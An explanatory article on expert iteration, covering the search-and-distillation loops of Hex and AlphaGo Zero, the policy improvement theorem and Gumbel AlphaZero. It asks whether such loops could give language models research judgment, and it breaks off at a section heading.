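# Expert Iteration and Research Judgment: Can Search Teach a Model Which Research to Pursue?

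## What are expert iteration and research judgment?

Expert iteration is a way of training a computer program to make decisions. The program has a fast method of choosing and a slow one, which uses the fast method many times to find a better answer. Training teaches the fast method to give the slow method's answers. Because the slow method relies on the fast one, it then improves too, and the cycle repeats. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the technique in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on the board game Hex. The same year, DeepMind built its Go program AlphaGo Zero around the same loop. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

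Research judgment, which many authors call research taste, is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and predicting which ideas will work. Experienced researchers have more of it than beginners and often cannot explain how they acquired it, which makes it look a little like a strong player's feel for a position in a game. Expert iteration works in games, but whether it could also produce this skill in an AI model is an open question.

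### A chess player at home

A club chess player looks at a middlegame position, and a capture seems right to her before she has calculated anything. That intuition is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability, written π(a|s), to each available move a in each position s. It is her fast policy because it doesn't involve looking ahead.

She plays the capture and loses. That evening she sets the position up again and spends an hour trying the few moves that look plausible, working out the replies and following each line some way down. This process, called search, turns up a winning quiet rook move that she would have played perhaps one time in ten. Her instinct still helped a lot, because it picked out the four moves worth examining from about thirty legal ones. A slow procedure like this, which calls the fast policy many times to get a better answer, is an amplifier. (Anthony and colleagues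 call it the expert, and the fast policy the apprentice. "Expert" here doesn't mean a human expert.) Game programs often use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations, spends more effort on the promising ones and counts how often it visited each first move.

A chess player cannot follow every line to checkmate, so after about six moves she stops and judges that White stands better. That judgment is a value estimate, a prediction of the game's result from that position. It approximates V^π(s), the average result of starting from position s and playing on with policy π. An evaluator is whatever supplies the final score. In chess, the rules determine it, so the result is not in dispute.

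Over the next weeks she drills this position and others like it until the rook move is the first one she sees. The equivalent for a program is distillation, which trains the fast policy to reproduce what the amplifier produced. Without this step, the improvement is limited to the position that was analysed. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that search finds strong actions from a single position but learns nothing that carries over to other positions, while neural networks can generalise. Distillation without search only copies what its teacher could already do.

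This works only if the moves she drills are better, on average and by real results, than the moves she would have played anyway. Such a change is called a policy improvement, meaning that the new policy π′ has a higher value V^π′(s) than the old policy's V^π(s), averaged over the positions she will actually face. Distillation copies mistakes as well as discoveries, so if her analysis was sloppy and the rook move actually loses, drilling it makes her more likely to play a losing move.

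### Language models as players

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. To write, it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Its developers set the numbers by training it to predict enormous quantities of existing text. In the chess player's terms, the model is a policy, the text so far is the position and the next piece of text is the move. For research, it is more convenient to treat the question as the position and the whole answer as one move.

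A model samples its answers at random, so asking it the same question twenty times gives twenty different answers. Each answer is a sample, and a sample is also a proposal when it is an untested idea, experiment plan or program. Best-of-n, about the simplest amplifier, samples n proposals and keeps the one that an evaluator scores highest. If each proposal is independently good with probability p, at least one of n is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 and n = 20, that is about 88%, compared with 10% for a single proposal.

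The 88% is the chance that at least one of the twenty answers is good, so keeping a good one still depends on the evaluator. If the answers are computer programs, the evaluator can find a good one by running tests. If they are research plans, the evaluator must distinguish a good plan from nineteen others that may read just as well, and an evaluator that chooses no better than chance brings the success rate back to 10%. A common substitute for tests is a language-model judge, a model that compares two candidates and picks the one it rates higher.

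Developers have two main ways to change a model after its first training. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on examples they choose, which makes similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Distilling an amplifier usually means fine-tuning the model on the answers the amplifier selected. Over many rounds, this can narrow the range of ideas the model proposes, which is called exploration collapse. Choosing the best of twenty samples doesn't help if all twenty contain the same idea.

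### The parts of research judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test that compares AI models with human specialists, defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It separates taste from implementation, which is writing, debugging and running code. Prediction belongs beside these as a separate skill, because researchers choose among experiments partly by how they expect each one to come out.

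Researchers disagree about which part of research judgment matters most. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses "taste" to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. Wei, in *Practicing AI research*, calls idea selection a huge multiplier on a researcher's impact and describes experiment design as typically straightforward. Jaffe and Sherburn fix the problem in advance and measure only experimental taste, by how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given score. Someone who matches an expert's result with half the compute has twice the experimental taste. This definition is measurable, but a model could score well on it and still be very bad at finding worthwhile problems.

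On Olah's account, the skill is slow to acquire because testing a research idea often takes months. A researcher therefore gets only a few verdicts on their taste each year, while a chess player can get ten in an evening. Most of his exercises provide much more feedback, though of lower quality. For example, a researcher can list ideas and have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, or watch what happens when someone else tries an idea the researcher had but never pursued.

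But a mentor's rating only stands in for the result, and it can be systematically wrong. Olah reprints an objection from Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher, who says that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that everyone at first called most of his best work useless. Olah grants that there is a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias. That warning seems right, because people who ignored good advice and got nowhere do not write about it. Still, if Szegedy is even half right, an evaluator built from expert opinion will underrate some of the most important ideas. An older book passage, reproduced in The Marginalian (2012), describes scientific taste as a feeling that a line of work is worth following, perhaps without knowing why. According to the passage, only the results can show how reliable that feeling is.

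### One week of computing time

Suppose a small team wants its language model to do better on school mathematics problems. It has one GPU (the kind of chip used to train such models) for one week, and three possible experiments that would each take the whole week. This computing budget is roughly realistic, since Jaffe and Sherburn allow 40 hours on a single GPU for each attempt at a task.

- The filter: clean the training text with one new method for removing poor-quality pages, then retrain.
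- The longer run: train the present model for twice as long.
- The survey: train forty tiny models, each on text cleaned by a different method, and see which method looks best.

In this invented example, the team guesses that the filter has a 30% chance of adding 4 points to the test score and otherwise adds nothing, so its expected gain is 1.2 points. They guess that the longer run will almost surely add 1 point and that the survey will add nothing this week. The filter is the best choice if these guesses are right. But if its true chance of working is below 25%, the longer run is better. At 20%, for example, the filter's expected gain is only 0.8 points. The team has no way to look up the true chance.

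The best choice can change again if the team has a second week. Doing the filter and the longer run one after the other has an expected gain of 2.2 points, if the gains add. If the team instead starts with the survey, and it raises the chance of finding a cleaning method that works to 80%, the second week alone has an expected gain of 3.2 points. The survey is then the best first experiment, even though it gains nothing itself. This depends on the tiny models ranking the methods as the full-sized one would. If they don't, the chance stays at 30% and the expected gain after two weeks is only 1.2 points, the lowest of the three outcomes.

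This small case involves every part of research judgment. The team chose school mathematics as the problem. It has to design the filter experiment with a comparison run, so that it can attribute any gain to the filter and not to some other change. If the score rises by half a point, the team has to decide whether that is a real effect or ordinary variation between training runs. The 30%, the 1 point and the 80% are value estimates, which the team had to make before it spent anything.

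Search takes the team much longer than it takes the chess player. She can take a move back in her head and try another, because the rules of chess determine exactly what position follows. The team has no such rules, so each look ahead takes a week. By the end, it knows how one experiment turned out but has learned little or nothing about the two it did not run.

The question about the loop has two parts. The first is whether any slow procedure can reliably improve on a model's first answer to "which of these three?", judged by what the experiments would really have shown. The second is whether training the model on the improved answers makes its first answers better, including on problems unlike the ones it trained on. If only the first part succeeds, the procedure would still be useful, but it would have to start from scratch each time.

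### Why the question has become pressing

By 2026, AI models were doing much of the work surrounding a choice like this one. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents (models that carry out multi-step work on a computer) independently completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Both companies' figures are self-reported and mostly concern carrying out work.

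The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what the agents write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says humans have an advantage in research taste and judgment "for now". The company argues that once a model can run the experiments, the question becomes "Which of these experiments is worth running?"

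Anthropic also argues that the gap may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI is incremental: people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. In its view, the work would still speed up even if models never acquired good taste, since people could set the direction and leave the rest to machines. That is plausible as far as human hours go, but experiments also use computing time, as Anthropic notes in the same article. If agents can write a hundred experiments in a week when the hardware can run only three, choosing those three matters more than it did when writing experiments was the slow part.

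Anthropic takes seriously both the possibility that models may eventually acquire research judgment, as they have other abilities they once lacked, and the possibility that more computing and data may not produce it. Expert iteration is one concrete proposal for how models might acquire it.

### Candidates for the amplifier's part

Each of these could take the place that search has in chess:

- Running experiments: try the options, perhaps in miniature as in the survey, and let the measured results pick the winner.
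- Evolutionary program search: a model rewrites programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round.
- Long deliberation: the model reasons at length about the filter, the longer run and the survey before it answers.
- Tournaments among proposals: the model samples many plans, and a judge, often another language model, compares them in pairs until one comes out on top.
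- Hindsight: wait until it is known which ideas succeeded, then train the model to prefer those from the information available beforehand.

The candidates that need less time and compute tend to have weaker evaluators. Deliberation and a tournament with a language-model judge can finish within minutes, but the score comes from a model's own opinion. If the model overrates filters, an hour of thought or a hundred pairwise comparisons may only make it more confident in them. A measured result can contradict the model, but to get one the team has to use some of its week on the GPU or, in the case of hindsight, wait until the outcome is known.

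## How does the loop work in Hex and Go?

Anthony and colleagues tested expert iteration on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Black wins by joining the north edge to the south edge with a chain of stones, and White wins by joining west to east. Only one player can complete a chain, so a program can quickly play a game to the end and identify the winner without any judgment. All the Hex experiments used a 9 × 9 board.

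### The algorithm, step by step

The fast policy, or apprentice, is a neural network that takes a Hex position and returns a probability for each empty cell. The amplifier, or expert, is a Monte Carlo tree search. Each iteration has four steps:

1. **Sample positions.** The current apprentice plays games against itself. The program keeps one position from each game, because positions from the same game resemble each other and teach less.
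2. **Search each position.** The expert analyses every sampled position at length and records a target, such as the move it would play.
3. **Train the apprentice.** The network learns to predict the expert's target from the position alone.
4. **Rebuild the expert.** The new apprentice goes inside the search, which makes the search stronger, and the next iteration begins.

The loop needs an expert before it has a trained network. In Hex, the first expert was plain tree search, which needed only the rules of the game and estimated how good a position was by playing random moves until the game ended.

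The apprentice's improvement in one iteration is limited by how far the expert is ahead of it and how closely the new apprentice can match the expert. Step 2 takes almost all the running time, because searching a position takes far longer than training on it. But the searches are independent, so many machines can share the work. Anthony and colleagues found that keeping the targets from earlier iterations, and adding new ones in smaller batches, worked much better than starting each iteration with an empty dataset.

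The search in step 2 runs 10,000 simulations from the position. A simulation follows moves through the tree that earlier simulations have built, adds a new position when it reaches the edge, and plays on at random until someone wins. It then adds the result to the record of every move it passed through. Inside the tree, it always takes the move a with the highest score in position s:

score(s, a) = r(s, a)/n(s, a) + c·√(log n(s)/n(s, a)) + w·π̂(a|s)/(n(s, a) + 1)

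Here n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, r(s, a) is the sum of the results, and n(s) is the number of visits to the position. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second grows while the search tries other moves, so the search eventually returns to this one. The third comes from the apprentice and uses π̂(a|s), the probability the network gives the move. The constants c and w set the weights of the second and third terms, respectively.

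Anthony and colleagues set w to 100. A move that the apprentice rates at 50% then starts with a bonus of 50, far larger than any average result between 0 and 1, so the search tries that move first. The bonus shrinks to 0.5 after 99 visits and to 0.05 after 999. By then the simulation results matter more than the apprentice's rating, and the search can favor a different move. When the simulations run out, the search plays the move it visited most.

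### Why visit counts beat the chosen move

The simplest target for step 3 is the move a* that the search chose. Training then minimises −log π(a*|s), which discards the information from the search about the other moves. Anthony and colleagues instead used the share of visits each move received, n(s, a)/n(s), as the target. Their loss is −Σ (n(s, a)/n(s))·log π(a|s), summed over all moves.

Suppose a search of 10,000 simulations visits move X 5,100 times and move Y 4,900 times, and finds that Z loses at once. X and Y are nearly equal, so choosing Y costs almost nothing. Here are two invented networks that both miss X, with their losses in natural logarithms:

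| | X | Y | Z | Loss on chosen move | Loss on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search result | 51% | 49% | 0% | | |
| Network that prefers Y | 10% | 89% | 1% | 2.30 | 1.23 |
| Network that prefers Z | 10% | 1% | 89% | 2.30 | 3.43 |

The chosen-move loss is the same for a harmless mistake and a blunder that loses the game. The visit-count loss is almost three times as high for the blunder, so training gives more weight to positions where a wrong choice matters.

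Anthony and colleagues trained one network on each target, using the same 100,000 positions. The two networks predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the chosen-move network and 47.7% for the visit-count network. But the visit-count network was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, and a 50-point rating advantage means winning about 57% of games. It made slightly more mistakes, so those mistakes were probably less serious. Visit counts also help inside the loop, because the next search uses the network's probabilities for every move, including those the current search did not choose.

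The same distinction would matter to the team with one GPU. If its best analysis slightly favours the filter over the survey, training the model to answer "the filter" discards the information that the choice was close.

### What the Hex experiments found

Anthony and colleagues first tested whether a network could learn to imitate a search. Training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, taken from games played by the latest version of the network, raised its strength by another 120 Elo. The network then won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from, so it played about as well with a single pass as the full search did.

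They then put this network inside the search, as in step 4, and the combination won 97% of its games against plain search. Running the network made the search about twice as slow, but giving plain search twice as many simulations instead raised its win rate against the original version to only 56%. The extra computing time therefore helped far more when it was used to run a network that guided the search.

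The next experiment compared the full loop with a standard form of reinforcement learning that started from the same network but did not use search. Over five training runs, expert iteration learned stronger policies from the same number of network evaluations, and it improved steadily at each iteration. Anthony and colleagues attribute the steady improvement to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the method from learning plans that only work against its current opponent.

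A longer run also trained the network to predict who would win. Ideally, it would have learned this value estimate from games between experts, but generating enough of those took too much computation, so the team used games between apprentices. The resulting estimate still made the expert much better, and the apprentice soon caught up. Later apprentices, even without searching, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

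The final system played against MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex uses a hand-built theorem prover to rule out bad moves, while the new system started from the rules alone. With 10,000 simulations per move, the new system won 75.3% of games against MoHex with 10,000 simulations and 59.3% against MoHex with 100,000. This is strong evidence that the loop works, but weaker evidence that it produced the best Hex player, because MoHex 2.0, which was not available for the match, was about 250 Elo stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board.

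### AlphaGo Zero's search and loss function

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues independently developed the same loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* and ran it with roughly 100,000 times more computation. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, uses one network that takes a position s and returns a vector p of move probabilities and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move.

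Its search has no random playouts. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network's v stands in for the result. Inside the tree, the search takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average of all the v estimates found beyond that move, and U plays the part of the apprentice's bonus in Hex:

U(s, a) = c_puct·P(s, a)·√(Σ N)/(1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, called the prior because it comes before the search. N(s, a) counts the visits to the move, Σ N counts the visits to all moves in the position, and c_puct is a constant. After the search, each move gets a probability π_a proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly these probabilities favour the most visited move. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1.

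AlphaGo Zero plays whole games against itself this way, with a search at every move. Each position then supplies a training example made up of the position, the search probabilities π and the eventual winner z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if they lost. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

- **(z − v)²** is the squared error of the value estimate. It makes v a better prediction of who wins when both sides play with search.
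- **−Σ π_a log p_a** is the same visit-count loss as in Hex. It is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π.
- **c‖θ‖²** penalises large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising its training positions. The constant c is very small, at 0.0001.

The first two terms correspond to the two halves of policy iteration, an older method that alternates between measuring how good a policy is and improving it. The search does both. Its visit counts give a better policy to copy, and the games it plays show how good that policy is.

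### One position, from prior to training target

Suppose a position early in a game has four sensible moves. The network prefers A, and 1,600 simulations with c_puct = 1 produce these invented numbers:

| Move | Prior P | Average value Q | Visits N | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.13 | 280 | 17.5% |
| B | 30% | 0.10 | 108 | 6.75% |
| C | 15% | 0.20 | 1,200 | 75% |
| D | 5% | 0.05 | 12 | 0.75% |

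The search began with A because of its high prior. As A's visits increased, its bonus fell and the search tried C. The positions after C turned out to be better, so the search kept returning to it. By the end, A's bonus was 0.5 × 40/281, or about 0.07, and C's was about 0.005. Adding Q gave every move a score of 0.20 or 0.21, which explains how the search divided its visits.

The final counts depend on both the values and the prior. In this example, N is roughly 40 × P/(0.205 − Q), so a move gets many visits if its prior is high or its value is close to the best. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes earlier work showing that visit counts approximate the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards high search values and limits movement away from the prior. Choosing moves directly from the exact solution gave better results in that work, so visit counts are a convenient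 target but probably not the best one.

The network trains on the last column. Its second loss term starts at 1.65 and would fall to 0.74 if the network's prior matched the target. Training pushes each move in proportion to the gap between target and prior, so C is pushed up strongly (its target is 75% and its prior 15%) and A is pushed down more weakly. If the network had predicted v = 0.10 and the player went on to win, the value term would add (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 to the loss.

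After many such updates, the network might give C 60% before any search. The next search from this position would then reach C sooner and spend more of its 1,600 simulations on the moves that follow it. If it found a strong reply that the first search had missed, C's value would drop and the next target would give C a lower probability. The loop can correct its own errors this way, provided that the deeper search exposes them.

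### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within its own first day of training. So in Go, predicting experts' choices and choosing well were different skills. The same could be true of research. A model that has learned which projects senior researchers approve of might choose worse projects than one that has learned from results.

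A second run used a network with twice as many layer blocks and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. With five seconds of search per move, this version reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. Silver and colleagues equate a 200-point advantage with a 75% chance of winning, so with a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would almost never beat the version with search.

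The raw network was still a very strong player. Its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 GPUs. Distillation had therefore put nearly all of that system's strength into a single pass of one network. But AlphaGo Zero always needed search to play its best, and search made it much stronger.

The gap is just as clear on ordinary hardware. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a small-budget chess program rated 1,658 when the network plays alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take under five seconds on one consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, much less than the earlier ones. If research judgment behaved the same way, training would make a model's first answer much better, but taking time to search would still improve its answers considerably.

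### The check before a new network takes over

AlphaGo Zero tested each new version of its network before using it to generate training games. Every 1,000 training steps, the program saved a new version and played it against the best version so far, with full search on both sides. If the new version won more than 55% of the 400 games, it began generating the training games. Otherwise, the previous best version continued to generate them.

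The 55% threshold makes it unlikely that a new version passes by luck. If two versions are equally strong, the chance that the new one wins more than 220 of 400 games is about 2%. The threshold also rejects most small improvements. A version that would win 52% of games in the long run passes only about one time in ten. Rejecting these versions does little harm, because training continues and a later version can pass once the gains have added up.

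The check measures the strength of the network and search together, the combination that generates the next round of targets. A network could therefore pass because it guides search better, even if it were no stronger when playing alone. Anthony and colleagues did not use such a check, partly because it would have taken too long on their budget, and their training was stable without it.

A research version of this check would be very slow. In the example of the team with one GPU, each result takes a week, so 400 results would take nearly eight years. The team could use smaller experiments or a judge's opinion instead, but the check would then be only as reliable as that substitute.

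### What can be copied from a search

A finished search produces a chosen move, a distribution of visits over all the moves, and the lines of play that led to the choice. Hex and Go networks learn from the distribution. Researchers have tried training language models on all three, because a language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers.

The distribution of visit counts is a good target for a network that will guide another search, but a worse one for a network that will play alone. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, worked with the strongest released chess network that plays without search, which had learned from the visit counts of Leela Chess Zero. They point out that a search can spread its visits over several moves because it goes on to check each one, while a network playing alone must commit to one. The training positions also came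 from games played with search, and a network playing alone is weaker and reaches different positions. In 71% of the puzzles the network got wrong, its second choice was the correct move.

Miłosz and colleagues then let the network play against itself without search and trained it on the results. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves that its original training favoured. Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved more on puzzles but lost about 260 Elo in real games. Training research judgment on a set of neat test questions could similarly raise test scores while making the judgment itself worse.

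**The move alone** can be enough if the model generates its own explanations for it. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used experts that give no explanations, mostly programs that compute near-optimal strategies for poker-like games. A language model received a rough description of the expert's choice and wrote eight explanations for it. The method kept at most two, and only those that made the model more likely to arrive at the expert's choice than its usual reasoning did. It then trained the model on those explanations, followed by the expert's exact move probabilities.

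In the larger games, the trained model came five times closer to the expert's strategy than the best expert-iteration baseline, in which the model reasoned forwards, kept its most accurate attempts and trained on those. The baseline also had a different target, because it copied its own best answers instead of the expert's. When Yang and colleagues picked explanations at random, the advantage disappeared, so the choice of explanation seems to have mattered a great deal. Their experts were fixed programs that the model could not improve, so the result covers only the distillation half of the loop.

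Training on the whole search trace, dead ends included, teaches a model how to search. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Training on correct solutions alone gave 17% success. Training on the full search, written out as one long text, gave 47%, and training on the search as a tree whose branches the model could explore separately gave 100%. The gains were much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no ready-made search tree, where the same three methods gave 55.8%, 55.9% and 61.6%. The tree-trained model also explores many branches when it answers, so much of its success comes from that search rather than from a better first guess.

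A language model's written search may not determine its answer. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examines language models playing four-in-a-row. The language models wrote out long lines of play, but the model of their choices that best explained their moves ignored the deeper positions. Training on such traces could teach a model to produce convincing analysis that has little effect on what it chooses.

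In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing networks on four small board games by self-play with search. They then turned each search into a short text with the chosen move, an alternative and, where available, the opponent's reply. A program replayed every line of play to confirm that it was legal. In their best method, one copy of the language model was given this text, while the other copy, the student, was given only the position and wrote its own answer. Training moved the student's word probabilities towards those of the copy that had the text.

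The small model Qwen3-4B-Base raised its win rate from 15% to 45% on 15 games it had not trained on. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although its training contained no mathematics. This looks like the kind of transfer that research judgment would need, but most of it did not come from search. A control trained in the same way on the moves of a simple rule-following program reached 35% on the games and 33.9 on the mathematics benchmarks, so search accounts for 10 of the 30 points gained in games and 2.7 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics.

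Other models gained less. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve at mathematics and did no better in games with search than with the control. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on, training directly on the written traces cut its win rate from 53.7% to 16.4% and its share of legal moves from 100% to 30.6%. The game-playing networks stayed fixed while the language models trained. Molfetta and colleagues never used an improved language model to guide a new search, which would have closed the loop.

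## When does a slow procedure reliably beat the fast policy it uses?

Repeating the loop helps only if the amplifier's choices are better than the fast policy's. In one idealised case, a theorem guarantees that they are at least as good. Real searches meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, and they can fail in several known ways, ending up no better than the policy they started from, or worse.

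### The policy improvement theorem

Let Q^π(s, a) be the average final result of taking action a in state s and then following the old policy π to the end. A state can be a position in a game or the stage a project has reached. The old policy's value V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions it would choose.

Suppose a new policy π′ satisfies this condition in every state s:

Σ π′(a|s)·Q^π(s, a) ≥ V^π(s)

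The sum runs over all actions. The condition means that using π′ for one move and then going back to π is at least as good, on average, as using π throughout. By the theorem, using π′ for every move is then also at least as good, so V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state. *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021) reproduces the textbook version, which covers policies that pick a single action in each state.

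For a game with a fixed number of moves, the proof swaps in the new policy one move at a time. Player 0 uses π for the whole game. Player 1 uses π′ for the first move and π afterwards, and by the condition does at least as well as Player 0. Player 2 uses π′ for the first two moves. Players 1 and 2 choose their first move in the same way, so they reach the same second positions equally often, and the condition at those positions means that Player 2 does at least as well as Player 1. The last player in the series uses π′ for every move. If s₀ is the start and s₁, s₂ and so on are the positions that π′ reaches, then

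V^π(s₀) ≤ E[V^π(s₁)] ≤ E[V^π(s₂)] ≤ … ≤ V^π′(s₀)

where E is an average over games. In a two-player game, the opponent's policy has to stay the same throughout.

Always taking the action with the highest Q^π meets the condition automatically. Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Iteration*, proves that this choice strictly improves the value of at least one state unless the policy is already optimal. With finitely many states and actions, repeating the step therefore reaches an optimal policy in a finite number of rounds. In his example, a server can work slowly or fast while up to twenty customers wait, and policy iteration took six rounds.

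The team with one GPU and two weeks may need more than one round of improvement. Suppose it habitually does the longer run and then the filter, for an expected gain of 2.2 points. Suppose also that if it ran the survey, it would ignore the results and run the filter anyway, for 1.2 points. The survey then looks worse than the longer run, so the team doesn't switch to it in the first round. But the first round does change what the team would do after a survey, so that it would now use the method that ranked best. That raises the survey's expected gain to 3.2 points, and in the second round the team switches to the survey.

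The first round improved a decision that the team had never faced. A loop that trains only on situations its current policy reaches would miss this improvement, which is one reason to build exploration into the search. The Hex search tries every available move at least once, and AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search.

The theorem also requires the true values of Q^π, but a real search has only estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the true best, because the search may overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. Over T decisions, the new policy could be up to 2εT worse than the old one. The actual loss is often much smaller. When Van Roy replaced the exact values in the queue example with a rough curve, the loop settled on switching to fast service at 9 waiting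 customers instead of the optimal 13, and performed almost as well.

### How much of the gap can training recover?

As in Hex, the amplifier's lead over the fast policy limits what one round can gain, and how much of that lead training captures depends on how well the new policy imitates the amplifier. If the fast policy solves 20% of problems and the amplifier solves 50%, a new policy that closes two thirds of the gap will solve 40%.

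Networks vary a lot in how much of a search's strength they recover by copying it. The Hex network ended up about as strong as the search it had copied. But Anthony and colleagues describe earlier work on Atari video games in which a network trained on 800,000 search moves still played much worse than the search. That work used only the search's chosen moves as training targets, which may explain part of the gap.

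Another obstacle in research is that an experiment can reveal facts nobody could have predicted from the proposal. Suppose only one of three text-cleaning methods works, and nothing in their descriptions indicates which. Running all three finds the right one every time, but a model trained on thousands of such results would still guess correctly only one time in three. The amplifier is far better than the fast policy here, but training the policy on the amplifier's results can't narrow the gap.

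### AlphaZero with too few simulations

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) showed that the search in AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, can make play worse even when every value it looks up is correct. This can happen when the search doesn't visit every available move, and a full-sized Go board has 362 possible moves.

Their example has three moves. The network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that can examine only the two most probable moves plays one of them and earns 0. Training on that search would also push the network away from the only good move. AlphaZero's random noise sometimes brings the third move into the search, but noise can also make a policy worse when it was already right.

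Danihelka and colleagues repaired the search with a different kind of randomness:

1. For each move a, draw a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and add it to log π(a). With this distribution, the move with the highest total is exactly a random draw from π.
2. Search the n moves with the highest totals.
3. Among those, play the move with the highest g(a) + log π(a) + h(q(a)), where q(a) is the value the search found and h is any increasing function.

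Let a be the move with the highest total in step 1, which is the move the fast policy would have played on this draw. Step 3 either keeps a or switches to another move b. Since b had a lower total, it can overtake a only if q(b) is higher than q(a). So the search does at least as well as the fast policy on every draw, and therefore also on average. In the three-move example, the good move is among the two searched about 49% of the time. With a steep enough h, the average result rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

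They also changed the training target. AlphaZero's visit counts give zero to every move the search skipped, which treats an untested move as a bad one. The new target assigns each skipped move the policy's average value, so the skipped moves keep their probabilities relative to one another.

The original method works well with large budgets, and the new one roughly matched it on full-sized Go and chess with 400 simulations per move. The new method did better with small budgets. MuZero is a version of AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules. On a 9 × 9 Go board, it failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, but with the Gumbel changes it learned reliably with 2.

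Research teams can usually test very few ideas. A team that can test three of a model's hundred proposals is much closer to the 2-simulation search than to the 400-simulation one. Testing the three proposals the model rates highest doesn't guarantee an improvement. If the test results were accurate, the team could guarantee one by drawing three proposals at random according to the model's probabilities and overriding the model's preference only when a result favours another proposal.

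### Poor value estimates in single-player problems

The Gumbel guarantee still depends on correct values, which are harder to learn when there is no opponent. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues, 2023) applies Gumbel AlphaZero to two single-player problems. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Job-shop scheduling means assigning operations to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible.

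The basic single-player version did well on small maps but poorly on larger ones. With 200 simulations per step, its tours were 0.6% longer than the shortest possible for 20 cities, 6.4% longer for 50 and 27.2% longer for 100. Its value network has to predict the length of the finished tour, rather than just who wins as in Go, and late in training the differences between good tours can be smaller than the network's errors.

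Pirnay and colleagues had the program compete with an earlier version of itself. Both build a tour of the same map, and the value network predicts only which tour will be shorter. With half as many simulations, this brought the excess for 100 cities down to 3.2%. On small scheduling problems, with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the better of their methods cut the excess from 29.0% to 16.6%. The network trained on the tours kept most of the benefit without search, building 100-city tours 4.3% longer than the best. The main results come from one random seed, but the competing versions also did better in shorter runs with four seeds.

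The program learned less reliably in a simpler contest, where it only had to beat the earlier version's final result and couldn't see how that version's solution was developing. On the small scheduling problems this cut the excess to 17.8%, almost as much as the full contest did. But on larger scheduling problems the program failed to learn, and its 100-city tours were 44.4% longer than the best. Seeing the earlier version's progress seems to matter most when the problem is large. Research is also a single-player problem where late gains are small, and it may be easier to predict whether a plan will beat last month's plan than to predict its score, though this would need testing on research itself.

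### When more search lowers accuracy

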